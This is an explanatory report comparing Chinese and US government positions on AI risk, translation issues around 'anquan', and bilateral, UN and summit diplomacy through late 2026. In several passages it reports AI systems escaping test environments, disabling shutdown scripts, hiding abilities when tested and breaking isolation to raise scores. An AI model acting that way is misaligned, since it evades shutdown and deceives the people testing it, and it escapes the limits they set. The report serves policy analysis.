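# China and the United States on AI risk: where they agree, where they differ, and proposals for dialogue through the UN and the AI summits

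## Background: the terms and the meetings so far

China and the United States lead the world in developing artificial intelligence. Since 2023 their governments have discussed its dangers with each other, with long breaks between talks. Both have acknowledged that people might misuse AI or lose control of it, but they disagree about which dangers matter most and who should deal with them.

Most of the concern is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Chinese and American companies build most of these models. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) credits the two countries with the majority of global advances in AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives twelve language systems as examples, of which five are Chinese, three are American,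 and the other four come from Canada, France, South Korea and Switzerland. These are only illustrations, so the count does not show who is ahead. American companies have mostly held a narrow lead. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, Silicon Valley was shocked at how close Chinese models had come.

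Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it, and its makers cannot recall it. A safety rule that bound only American companies would therefore not cover a substantial share of the most advanced models, even for users in the United States. Binding only Chinese companies would leave out even more of them.

### The risks and their names

Governments asked for the *International AI Safety Report* at the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the 2026 edition. China is on the published list of nominators and the United States is not, although many of the writers work at American universities. The report's three categories of risk (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) are therefore common vocabulary among researchers more than language that both governments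 have adopted.

Malicious use, or misuse, is harm that people do with AI on purpose. Bengio and colleagues include scams, blackmail, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. They found that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use AI in cyber operations, but could not determine how much material obstacles still hinder someone who wants to make a biological weapon.

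Malfunctions are failures that nobody intended. Most are mundane, such as an invented fact or a faulty piece of code. The most extreme is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot promptly stop or correct it. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for cases where control is impossible or extremely costly to regain. They say this would require a system able to undermine human control (by hiding its actions from monitors, for instance), a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity, such as access to cloud computers. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

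Bengio and colleagues reviewed evidence up to December 2025 and saw early signs of these abilities, but not at a level that would allow loss of control in their strict sense. That judgement is now a year old. Xiao recounts a later incident in which an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, reportedly escaped during a test into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. The episode arguably counts as loss of control in the looser sense, but it does not meet the strict definition because people regained control.

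Systemic risks arise from the spread of AI through society and the economy, even without an attack or a malfunction. Bengio and colleagues discuss lost jobs and the weakening of people's ability to think and choose for themselves. The European Union's AI Act uses the same term for the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, so readers of both texts can easily confuse the two meanings.

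Small changes to such definitions matter in diplomacy. Xiao Qian, the deputy head of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, recommends the three categories as a framework for talks between the two governments, but describes the first as misuse by non-state actors. Bengio and colleagues don't limit misuse in this way. Xiao's version suits negotiators because it gives both governments a common enemy in terrorists and criminals. But it also leaves the use of AI by one government against the other, which may be what each fears most, out of the heading. Xiao's own proposals cover some of this, including through a voluntary list of AI-enabled cyber activities that both sides would treat as unacceptable.

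Chinese-led work also classifies the risks differently. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) groups them under five headings: misuse and crime, the integrity of information, critical systems, effects on social cognition and structure, and catastrophic and existential risks. Two of its three lead authors work at Beijing institutions. The paper places loss of control under the last heading, with deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities, and separately from everyday errors. It also defines "frontier AI" to include agents and robots that run on frontier models, and it excludes military uses. It states that its authors do not speak for any country.

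### Anquan: safety or security

Each government reads much of the other's published material in translation, and the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) is particularly hard to translate. It means both safety (protection against accidents and unforeseen failures) and security (protection against deliberate abuse or attack). Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, explains that the word can therefore refer to the extreme risks associated with "AI safety" outside China, to the cybersecurity of models, or to the control of politically sensitive content. Some analysts write "safety/security" when the context does not show which meaning is intended.

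China's national standard for generative AI services, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), shows how hard it can be to choose between "safety" and "security" in English. It applies to companies that offer the public AI-generated text, images, audio or video. Its own English title uses "basic security requirements", but translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology chose "Basic Safety Requirements". They explained in a note that the standard mainly covers accidents and unforeseen problems, and to a lesser degree abuse or sabotage. They still used "security" in the passage on auditing code for vulnerabilities.

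Much of this "safety" standard is about content rather than tests for dangerous capabilities. Companies must ensure that at least 90 percent of a model's sampled output is free of 31 listed risks. In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Alex Colville notes that violations of "core socialist values", such as "undermining national unity", top the list. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek named none and instead described the government's efforts to protect traditional cultures. Alibaba's model named some, along with government-sponsored ones.

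However, the list mixes concerns that would be familiar anywhere with others that stem from internet censorship. Georgetown's summary of the standard's 2024 forerunner, National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, includes algorithmic bias, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement, as well as guidelines for questions about China's political system and history.

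Readers who understand *anquan* differently have drawn opposite conclusions from the same text. In December 2024 Chinese AI companies signed a pledge whose English version promised "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, saw a "strong similarity" with foreign thinking about catastrophic risk. Colville noted that ten of the seventeen signatories had contributed to the content standards, and read the pledge as a Party-led initiative that puts political security first. His evidence is strong on what chatbots may tell people in China, but weaker on what *anquan* means elsewhere. The standard was written mainly for services that can shape public opinion, so content rules were bound to dominate it.

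Sheehan interprets the word from its context. In July 2024 the Communist Party leadership called, in its official English translation, for oversight systems to ensure the "safety" of AI. The call follows passages on disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosafety, and the Party dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan concluded that the leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind, not censorship, but he could not tell which threats. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while a commentary in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, discussed the safety of large models.

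Official English texts still use both "security" and "safety". In July 2026 President Xi Jinping wanted AI to be "secure and controllable", as quoted by Xiao. In November, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), he spoke of guarding against "safety risks". Both words very likely translate *anquan*. An American official who reads the first phrase as a demand about national security and the second as a worry about accidents may see a distinction that is not in the Chinese. The English words are also not neutral in Washington. Siddiqui and colleagues observed in 2025 that the Trump administration was avoiding the term "safety".

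### Official talks, unofficial talks and readouts

In official talks, which diplomats call Track 1, government representatives act for their states. Unofficial talks, or Track 2, bring together scholars, scientists and former officials, who cannot commit a government to anything and so are freer to explore ideas. According to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), that centre and the Brookings Institution in Washington have worked together on AI since October 2019. Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has brought together Chinese and Western scientists since 2023.

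Unofficial talks matter more for AI than for many other subjects because companies, universities and specialist groups hold much of the knowledge about frontier AI, while governments hold the power to decide. Xiao calls this an "expertise-authority gap". Official and unofficial talks are also less sharply separated in China. Sheehan writes that senior academics there often have more say in policy than their American counterparts, while technology executives often dominate the debate in the United States. Xue Lan, for example, chaired an advisory committee on AI governance for China's science ministry and in 2023 co-wrote a paper on extreme AI risks with Western researchers.

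After an official meeting, each government usually publishes its own account, called a readout, and the two may differ. President Joe Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023. The White House reported that they had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and to improve its safety through government talks. Xinhua, China's state news agency, mentioned only that a dialogue between governments on AI was one area for more cooperation. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* sets the two versions side by side. Both indicate that the leaders wanted a dialogue, but only the American version indicates that they wanted it in order to reduce risk.

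In Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, the sentence about AI reports only what Xi said. The account uses the phrase "the two sides agreed" only when describing an action plan for overall relations. It is therefore solid evidence of what China asked for on AI, but tells us little about what President Donald Trump accepted.

### Where the two governments meet

Bilateral talks involve only the two governments. They are the natural place for military matters and for warnings that neither side wants to make public, but they depend heavily on relations between them. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, under Biden (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). In September 2026, Xiao complained that more than two years had passed without another round.

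Nearly every country has a seat at the United Nations, including the many that build no frontier models but are affected by those built elsewhere. In 2024, China co-sponsored a US-led General Assembly resolution on AI. In August 2025, the Assembly created a scientific panel to assess evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue where governments meet to discuss it.

The AI summits are a looser arrangement. A host government invites other states, companies and researchers, who may sign a declaration. After Bletchley Park, the summits moved to Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and India (2026). Companies can also make their own commitments, even if their governments don't sign. In Seoul, the Chinese government did not join the statement that other governments issued, but the Chinese company Zhipu signed the companies' safety commitments.

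A single trip can serve more than one purpose. Trump was in Shenzhen in November 2026 for a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, and met Xi there. The main dates so far are these:

- November 2023, Bletchley Park: both governments attend the first AI summit.
- November 2023, California: Biden and Xi meet.
- May 2024, Geneva: officials hold the first US–China government talks on AI.
- November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi meet again.
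- 13–15 May 2026, Beijing: Trump pays a state visit, the first by a US president in nine years according to Fudan University (2026).
- 24 September 2026, Washington: Xi visits the White House, the occasion for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).
- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen: Trump and Xi meet during the Asia-Pacific summit.

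## The Chinese government's position

The Chinese government wants to develop AI quickly while keeping it under human control, and it wants all states to take part in writing the international rules. Chinese texts on AI differ in authority. Xi Jinping's speeches and the Foreign Ministry's statements are official policy. The AI Safety Governance Frameworks of 2024, 2025 and 2026 are non-binding advice to companies from National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), a standards body under the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Essays in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, show what the Party is willing to print but are not policy decisions. Scholars speak for themselves, even when they advise ministries.

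China's basic diplomatic text on AI is the Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Xi announced it at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries involved in China's overseas infrastructure programme, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The ministry followed it with the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published during that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. Much of each text is aimed at countries that will buy AI rather than build it. Only one of the Action Plan's thirteen points is mainly about safety, and most of the others concern infrastructure, data, industry, energy, technical standards and help for poorer countries.

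### Development and safety together

In the Initiative, the ministry asks countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security". The Chinese word for "security" here, *anquan*, covers accidents as well as attacks. Part of the reasoning is that falling behind is itself a danger. In a *Qiushi* article, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("Accurately Grasping the AI Frontier and the Competitive Landscape"), Yu Xiaohui (2026), the head of a state research academy, called faster AI development a strategic question for China.

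The Chinese government also argues that nobody can foresee what AI will do, so rules fixed too early would be the wrong ones. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) recommends regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies can try new uses under supervision and make mistakes without serious harm. It also recommends that the state act promptly against threats to the public, national security or human survival. The ministry adds that AI can help prevent AI risks, in which case more technical progress also means better safeguards.

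Chinese commentators present China's approach as a middle way. Zhong Yan (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?"), argued on *Qiushi*'s website that the European Union regulates so strictly that it hinders innovation, while the United States leaves AI to the market and neglects safety. The article's example was the escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. That incident is weak evidence of a national difference, since a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, got past the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute a month later (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026).

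The phrase "equal emphasis" also overstates the balance. TC260 repeats it in Framework 3.0, but in the same sentence calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务). In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) judged that China gave more weight to development than to risk in both its statements and its actions.

### Sovereignty and who writes the rules

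Under the ministry's Initiative, sovereignty over AI means that companies supplying AI abroad must obey the laws of the country they supply, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in another state's affairs. The stated reason is that countries of any size or social system should have an equal right to develop and use the technology.

In a November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), Qing Yuan (青原) argues that no single model of regulation will suit all countries because their values differ. Qing Yuan writes that Western countries start from the rights of the individual, while developing countries seek to reconcile individual and public interests and care more about a fair chance to develop. Qing Yuan therefore expects them to draw ethical limits in different places.

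This is in tension with another claim in the essay, that AI risks cross borders so fast that no country can handle them alone. If that is right, a government that supervises its developers badly endangers other countries too, and its choice of rules is not purely its own business. Qing Yuan proposes making national rules compatible and setting safety "red lines" that nobody may cross, but does not say who would decide that a state had crossed one.

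The case for developing countries rests on how unevenly AI is spread. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87 percent of large models, 86 percent of AI start-ups and 91 percent of AI venture investment. Many other countries lack the computing power and local-language data to build models, and so have little influence when others negotiate the rules. The broad point is hard to dispute, but the 87 percent figure seems to be old or to use an unusual count. Stanford University counted 50 notable models from American companies in 2025 and 30 from Chinese ones, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). China alone would then have far more than the 13 percent left for all developing countries.

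Beijing wants poorer countries to receive practical help as well as a say in AI governance. In the Action Plan, it urges leading AI countries to build infrastructure and joint laboratories with poorer ones, train their people and recognise each other's safety assessments. In July 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments issued a further plan with measures in eight areas, including access to computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

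The ministry objects to small groups for the same reason. Rules written by a few rich countries would bind or exclude the rest, so it wants the United Nations to be the main channel. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, along with technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures (in practice, mainly American export controls on chips). TC260's Framework 3.0 lists such controls as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software.

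Remarks by American officials have given this complaint some support. In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of putting "U.S. values" into AI models and then rolling them out to the world. Fudan University interpreted his remarks as a bid to set global norms.

### Growing concern about extreme risks

The 2023 Initiative mentioned human control only as one item in a list of developers' duties, alongside accurate data and explainable systems. The technical texts went further. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, of September 2024, described a scenario that could not be ruled out, in which a future AI obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control.

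A year later, TC260's Framework 2.0 added that this might follow a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" part of a governing principle. The Straits Times reports that the regulator then posted on its website an expert's explanation that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

Framework 2.0 also gives more detail on countermeasures. Sheehan and Singer highlight its call for humans to make the final decision at critical stages, and for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in extreme situations. The document warns that extremists might learn from AI how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and proposes keeping sensitive material out of training data. The framework calls this danger a "loss of control" over knowledge, although it is a risk of misuse. It also acknowledges that criminals could retrain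 open-source models for harm, but proposes little beyond better assessment of flaws that pass from one model to the next.

Sheehan and Singer concluded that the main audience for TC260's framework was domestic, although TC260 published an official English translation and linked the project to Xi's Initiative. TC260 released Framework 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event, a week before a UN meeting that would have given it a far larger foreign audience, and the first version had already led to new Chinese standards. This is good evidence that the officials involved take the subject seriously, but weaker evidence of how they would act if safety and growth conflicted.

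In July 2026 Xi himself told the Shanghai conference that AI should "always remain under human control", and asked how people should live with machines that begin to think. He repeated the demand to Trump at the White House on 24 September, according to the Chinese readout quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). The preceding sentence in the readout is about jointly preventing misuse, so Xi raised misuse and loss of control together.

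Xinhua announced Framework 3.0 between those two speeches, on 14 September, in *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework now describes events as well as scenarios. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of models that recognised a test and hid their abilities. It also mentions models that broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to improve a test score. The preface says that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" tendency, with models optimising and repeatedly improving themselves, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human control. The framework calls for work to begin on internationally agreed guidelines for catastrophic risks.

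Other official warnings are about American AI. The day before the release, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that advanced US models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. His ministry evidently sees a more immediate danger in what an adversary might do with a powerful model that works as intended.

### The Qiushi essay of November 2026

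Qing Yuan's essay has the starkest wording so far. It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and even threaten human survival. "Intelligence explosion" usually means a runaway process in which AI builds ever better AI. The essay gives this warning one sentence, after passages on forged recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons.

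Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong. However, according to the same post, some Chinese readers take the key term in the looser sense of an "intelligence burst", and some may see the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

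The stronger translation seems more likely, because TC260 had described recursive self-improvement in plain terms two months earlier. The journal's website ran the passage again on 27 November, in *Qiushi*'s *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?").

The essay's policy proposals are much milder than its warning. Qing Yuan calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for AI to stay under human control, but not for slower development. The essay recommends that international cooperation start with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health, to build trust. Its sentence on human survival is not evidence that Beijing would accept a pause.

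### What developers must do

China's binding rules mainly cover what companies offer to the public. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. The service's output must respect the content limits in the national standard. Other rules require labels on AI-generated material. The 2023 measures exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover a system that broke out during internal testing, as OpenAI's did.

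In May 2026 the regulator and other departments issued guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times, they require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, with users keeping the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. They are closer to the concerns of frontier safety researchers than the content rules are, though a requirement to get better at something is harder to enforce than a fixed test.

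Much of the rest is voluntary, including the Frameworks' advice on weapons knowledge and circuit breakers. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, but Beijing has not proposed, as Anthropic has, placing independent monitors inside AI companies. Neither the Chinese companies' pledge of December 2024 nor Zhipu's signature in Seoul has legal force. Closely supervising every developer would also be a large task, since China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence figure cited in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026).

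Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn voluntary guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States would. They note that TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards four months after the first Framework, and sought organisations to write a standard on grading risks ten days after the second.

Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law, The Straits Times reported. Such a law would close the gap in the 2023 measures if it covered development and testing, but Sun's statement does not impose new duties on developers.

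China's nearest counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing universities, laboratories and state research bodies. Leading Chinese AI experts built it themselves, according to a 2025 Carnegie study cited in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group focused on extinction risk. The association gives foreign institutes someone to talk to, but it has no power to regulate and cannot make Chinese companies hand over models for testing.

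### Where scholars go beyond official policy

Chinese scholars often express views that the government has not, and foreign readers sometimes quote these as official positions. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects several views from around Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank, argued that only China and the United States have the capacity to lead the world towards effective AI governance, whereas the official position is that the United Nations should be the main channel. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University was closer to the official position. She favoured exchanges on incidents and testing methods, but wrote that China would not accept a passive role in frameworks that Washington alone defines, and that the process must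 include developing countries.

Some scholars are also blunter about competition than official texts, where the stated aim is to close the divide between rich and poor countries. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng urged Beijing to use "state subsidies, financial support, diplomatic pressure" to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. His essay shows that a policy of generous access and a campaign for market share could look much the same from outside, though it does not prove that the official aim is a pretext.

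### Censorship and influence abroad

Critics say that Beijing's safety language also protects the Party's control over information. Sheehan and Singer found that concern about political content has driven China's binding AI rules more than any other concern, and they expect that to continue. They link even the fear of AI escaping human control to this concern, because such a system would also escape the Party's control. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* traces the attitude to the Party's older idea of "managing society", which holds that society is inherently unstable and that the state must monitor and sometimes suppress it to prevent chaos. If that is right, officials may sincerely see banned political topics and instructions for making a weapon as threats to the same social order.

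The criticism also applies abroad, because Chinese models can retain their political limits when used in other countries. A ministry in Africa or Central Asia that builds low-cost translation services on one may find that it also gives evasive answers about Xinjiang. Users of open-weight models can retrain them to remove such limits, but many will lack the skill or the motive.

Beijing replies that each state may regulate AI according to its own conditions, and that the charge of imposing values applies more to others. Qing Yuan accuses "individual countries", clearly meaning mainly the United States, of treating all of AI as a national security matter, forming clubs outside the United Nations and forcing a single standard of values on everyone. The ministry can add that its Initiative opposes using AI to spread disinformation or interfere in other states.

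This is a reasonable answer to anyone who wants all countries to adopt American or European rules on speech. It does not help Chinese citizens, who cannot vote out the officials who set the content rules. It also does not fully protect users abroad. The Initiative requires suppliers to obey local law, but a Chinese company can leave its political limits in place where local law does not address them. Talks on extreme risks do not have to settle these disagreements. TC260 treats shutdown, self-replication and weapons knowledge as separate problems from banned content, so American negotiators could discuss them without endorsing China's content rules.

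## The US government's position

The Trump administration holds that the best protection against dangerous AI is for the United States to stay ahead in AI development. It opposes requiring licences for new models and does not want an international body in charge of AI. But it is willing to discuss particular dangers with China, above all that terrorists and criminals will get hold of powerful models.

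The main documents are the AI Action Plan of July 2025 and Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. Both mostly give tasks to federal agencies and impose few duties on companies. President Trump's remarks are often blunter than either document. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the talks with China and has explained the administration's reasoning more fully than any other official.

### Leadership as a safeguard

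The Action Plan's full title begins "Winning the Race". In its opening statement, Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative (reproduced by Chiang on a personal website). *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. To keep the US ahead, the plan proposes to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" that hold back private companies (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025).

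Part of the case for US leadership in AI is that, if AI decides which country is most powerful, a rival that led in it could threaten the United States in ways that no safety rule would prevent. In June 2026, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

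The administration also expects the leading country to set the standards that others follow. In a June 2026 speech, *American Economic Statecraft in the 21st Century*, Bessent argued that a nation that does not help write the rules of the next economy will have to answer to those who do, and that the world economy would become more coercive if authoritarian states wrote them. His examples were digital currencies and payment systems, but he also listed AI among the sources of national power.

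Bessent also argues that the US lead makes diplomacy possible. In May he said that the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" on AI "because we are in the lead", according to Awesome Capital's *Bessent* (2026). He did not think these discussions would happen if China were ahead. Nobody can test this, because China has never been ahead. But Beijing has asked for talks on AI since 2023, so the lead may explain Washington's comfort with talking better than it explains Beijing's.

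In April, Bessent put the American lead at only three to six months, the Miami Herald reported. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that in October he described Chinese models as 80 or 90 percent as powerful as American ones, "without guardrails" and available anywhere in the world. Since a criminal needs only a model that is good enough, on Bessent's own figures American leadership delays this kind of misuse by months at most.

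Those months can still help defenders. Anthropic's Mythos, announced in April 2026, is very good at finding flaws in software, and whoever has such a model first can repair the flaws before attackers have an equal one. The Treasury worked with the eleven largest American banks to do this and planned to extend the work to smaller ones, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. This is probably the best argument that being ahead makes people safer. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because the country with the most advanced models is likely to face that danger first. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, for example, came from an American company.

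### From Biden's order to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The previous administration's AI policy started with the risks. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, according to the law firm Linklaters. Companies training the largest models had to tell the government and share their safety test results, but they did not need government permission to release a model. Biden's officials also set up an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards.

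Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. He soon replaced it with an order on "Removing Barriers to American Leadership" in AI. That order was the starting point for the Action Plan, according to White & Case's *White House unveils comprehensive AI strategy*. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety".

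Much of the testing continued. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release, focusing on cyber, biological and chemical risks. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the institute in 2024, under Biden. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since signed agreements too, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

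The Action Plan also supports research that safety specialists had long wanted. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists model evaluations, biosecurity and interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. Law and language therefore changed more from Biden to Trump than technical work did. A reporting requirement for companies ended, and the government began to describe the dangers as matters of national security.

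### The order of June 2026

The AI model Mythos led the administration to do more, because officials worried that models with its skills would help attackers. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order on frontier models and cybersecurity. The law firm Lewis Brisbois called the order a notable departure for an administration that had consistently resisted anything that might slow innovation.

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) credits America's lead partly to its refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". It also acknowledges that advanced AI brings new national security concerns, and sets up a procedure for dealing with them. Agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides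 which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

All of this is voluntary for developers. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The order's threshold depends only on cyber abilities, so it could miss a model that is poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a pathogen. CAISI's agreements, which are also voluntary, may cover such a model. The order does not mention loss of control.

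Trump had been due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days of access (Washington Technology, 2026, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*). Losing two months of access is serious if testers need that time to find out what a model can do, though a longer wait would also have delayed banks and hospitals in using the model for defense.

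The order relies on criminal law for much of the rest, directing the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecution may deter criminals within reach of American courts, but it is less likely to deter hackers who work for a foreign government, and it cannot deter an AI agent that attacks without being told to.

The administration expects developers to manage that last danger. Bessent told Axios that people at the AI companies "have to accept responsibility", Brown reports. Asked about executives who warn that they could lose control of their models, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down." He called the administration's aim "safe acceleration" and said that it reserves the right to intervene if a company presses ahead despite safety concerns. Order 14409 does not give the government the power to intervene in this way, so it would need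 authority from another law.

Defenders of the voluntary approach can argue that companies share more with officials who are not about to punish them, and that compulsory testing would favour the largest firms. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, similarly argues that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the safety regime that OpenAI and Anthropic propose. But outsiders cannot tell whether the voluntary approach is working. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, notes that the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August 2026 but did not publish it.

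### What Washington will discuss, and with whom

The administration wants talks with Beijing on a short list of dangers. In May, Bessent spoke of agreeing on best practices so that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". By the autumn, according to Brown, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed uncontrolled AI agents as well as non-state actors' use of AI for cyber or biological threats. Washington had thus added loss of control to its agenda within about four months, although its June order does not address that risk.

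Bessent also told Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, that he wanted the talks to cover both open- and closed-weight models and to avoid "bifurcation of our two systems". Open models matter to Washington because many of the best are Chinese. Bessent believes Beijing had underestimated them until incidents such as one in which a Kimi model sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. This may be true, but it is an American official's account of Chinese thinking. China's security minister publicly expressed more concern about Mythos.

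Officials kept US controls on chip exports out of the September talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). This follows from the idea that the US lead in AI protects the country. On that view, it would make little sense to trade away part of the lead for a promise about safety.

The same reasoning explains US hostility to central international governance of AI. A world body with authority over AI would give China and others a say over American companies, which build most of the leading models. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and his administration had refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in 2025. The administration does want international standards, provided Americans lead in writing them. At a G7 meeting in June 2026, Trump and the heads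 of leading AI companies discussed a US-led effort to coordinate such standards, Curi and Caputo report.

An American-led group can probably agree faster than the United Nations, and its members already have much in common. But it cannot bind China, whose open models are a large part of the problem Bessent describes, and Beijing says it will not accept exclusive groups of this kind. Direct talks between the two governments partly address this limitation, since Washington can raise its concerns there without giving any outside body authority over American developers.

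### September 2026: no guardrails at home, talks abroad

Trump and Bessent seemed to be pursuing different policies in September 2026. On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each government warn the other about serious AI incidents. On 24 September, the morning of Xi's visit to the White House, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic, but wrote, "I want to leave it exactly where it is" and "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that he would maintain his long-standing opposition to guardrails. On 26 September, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

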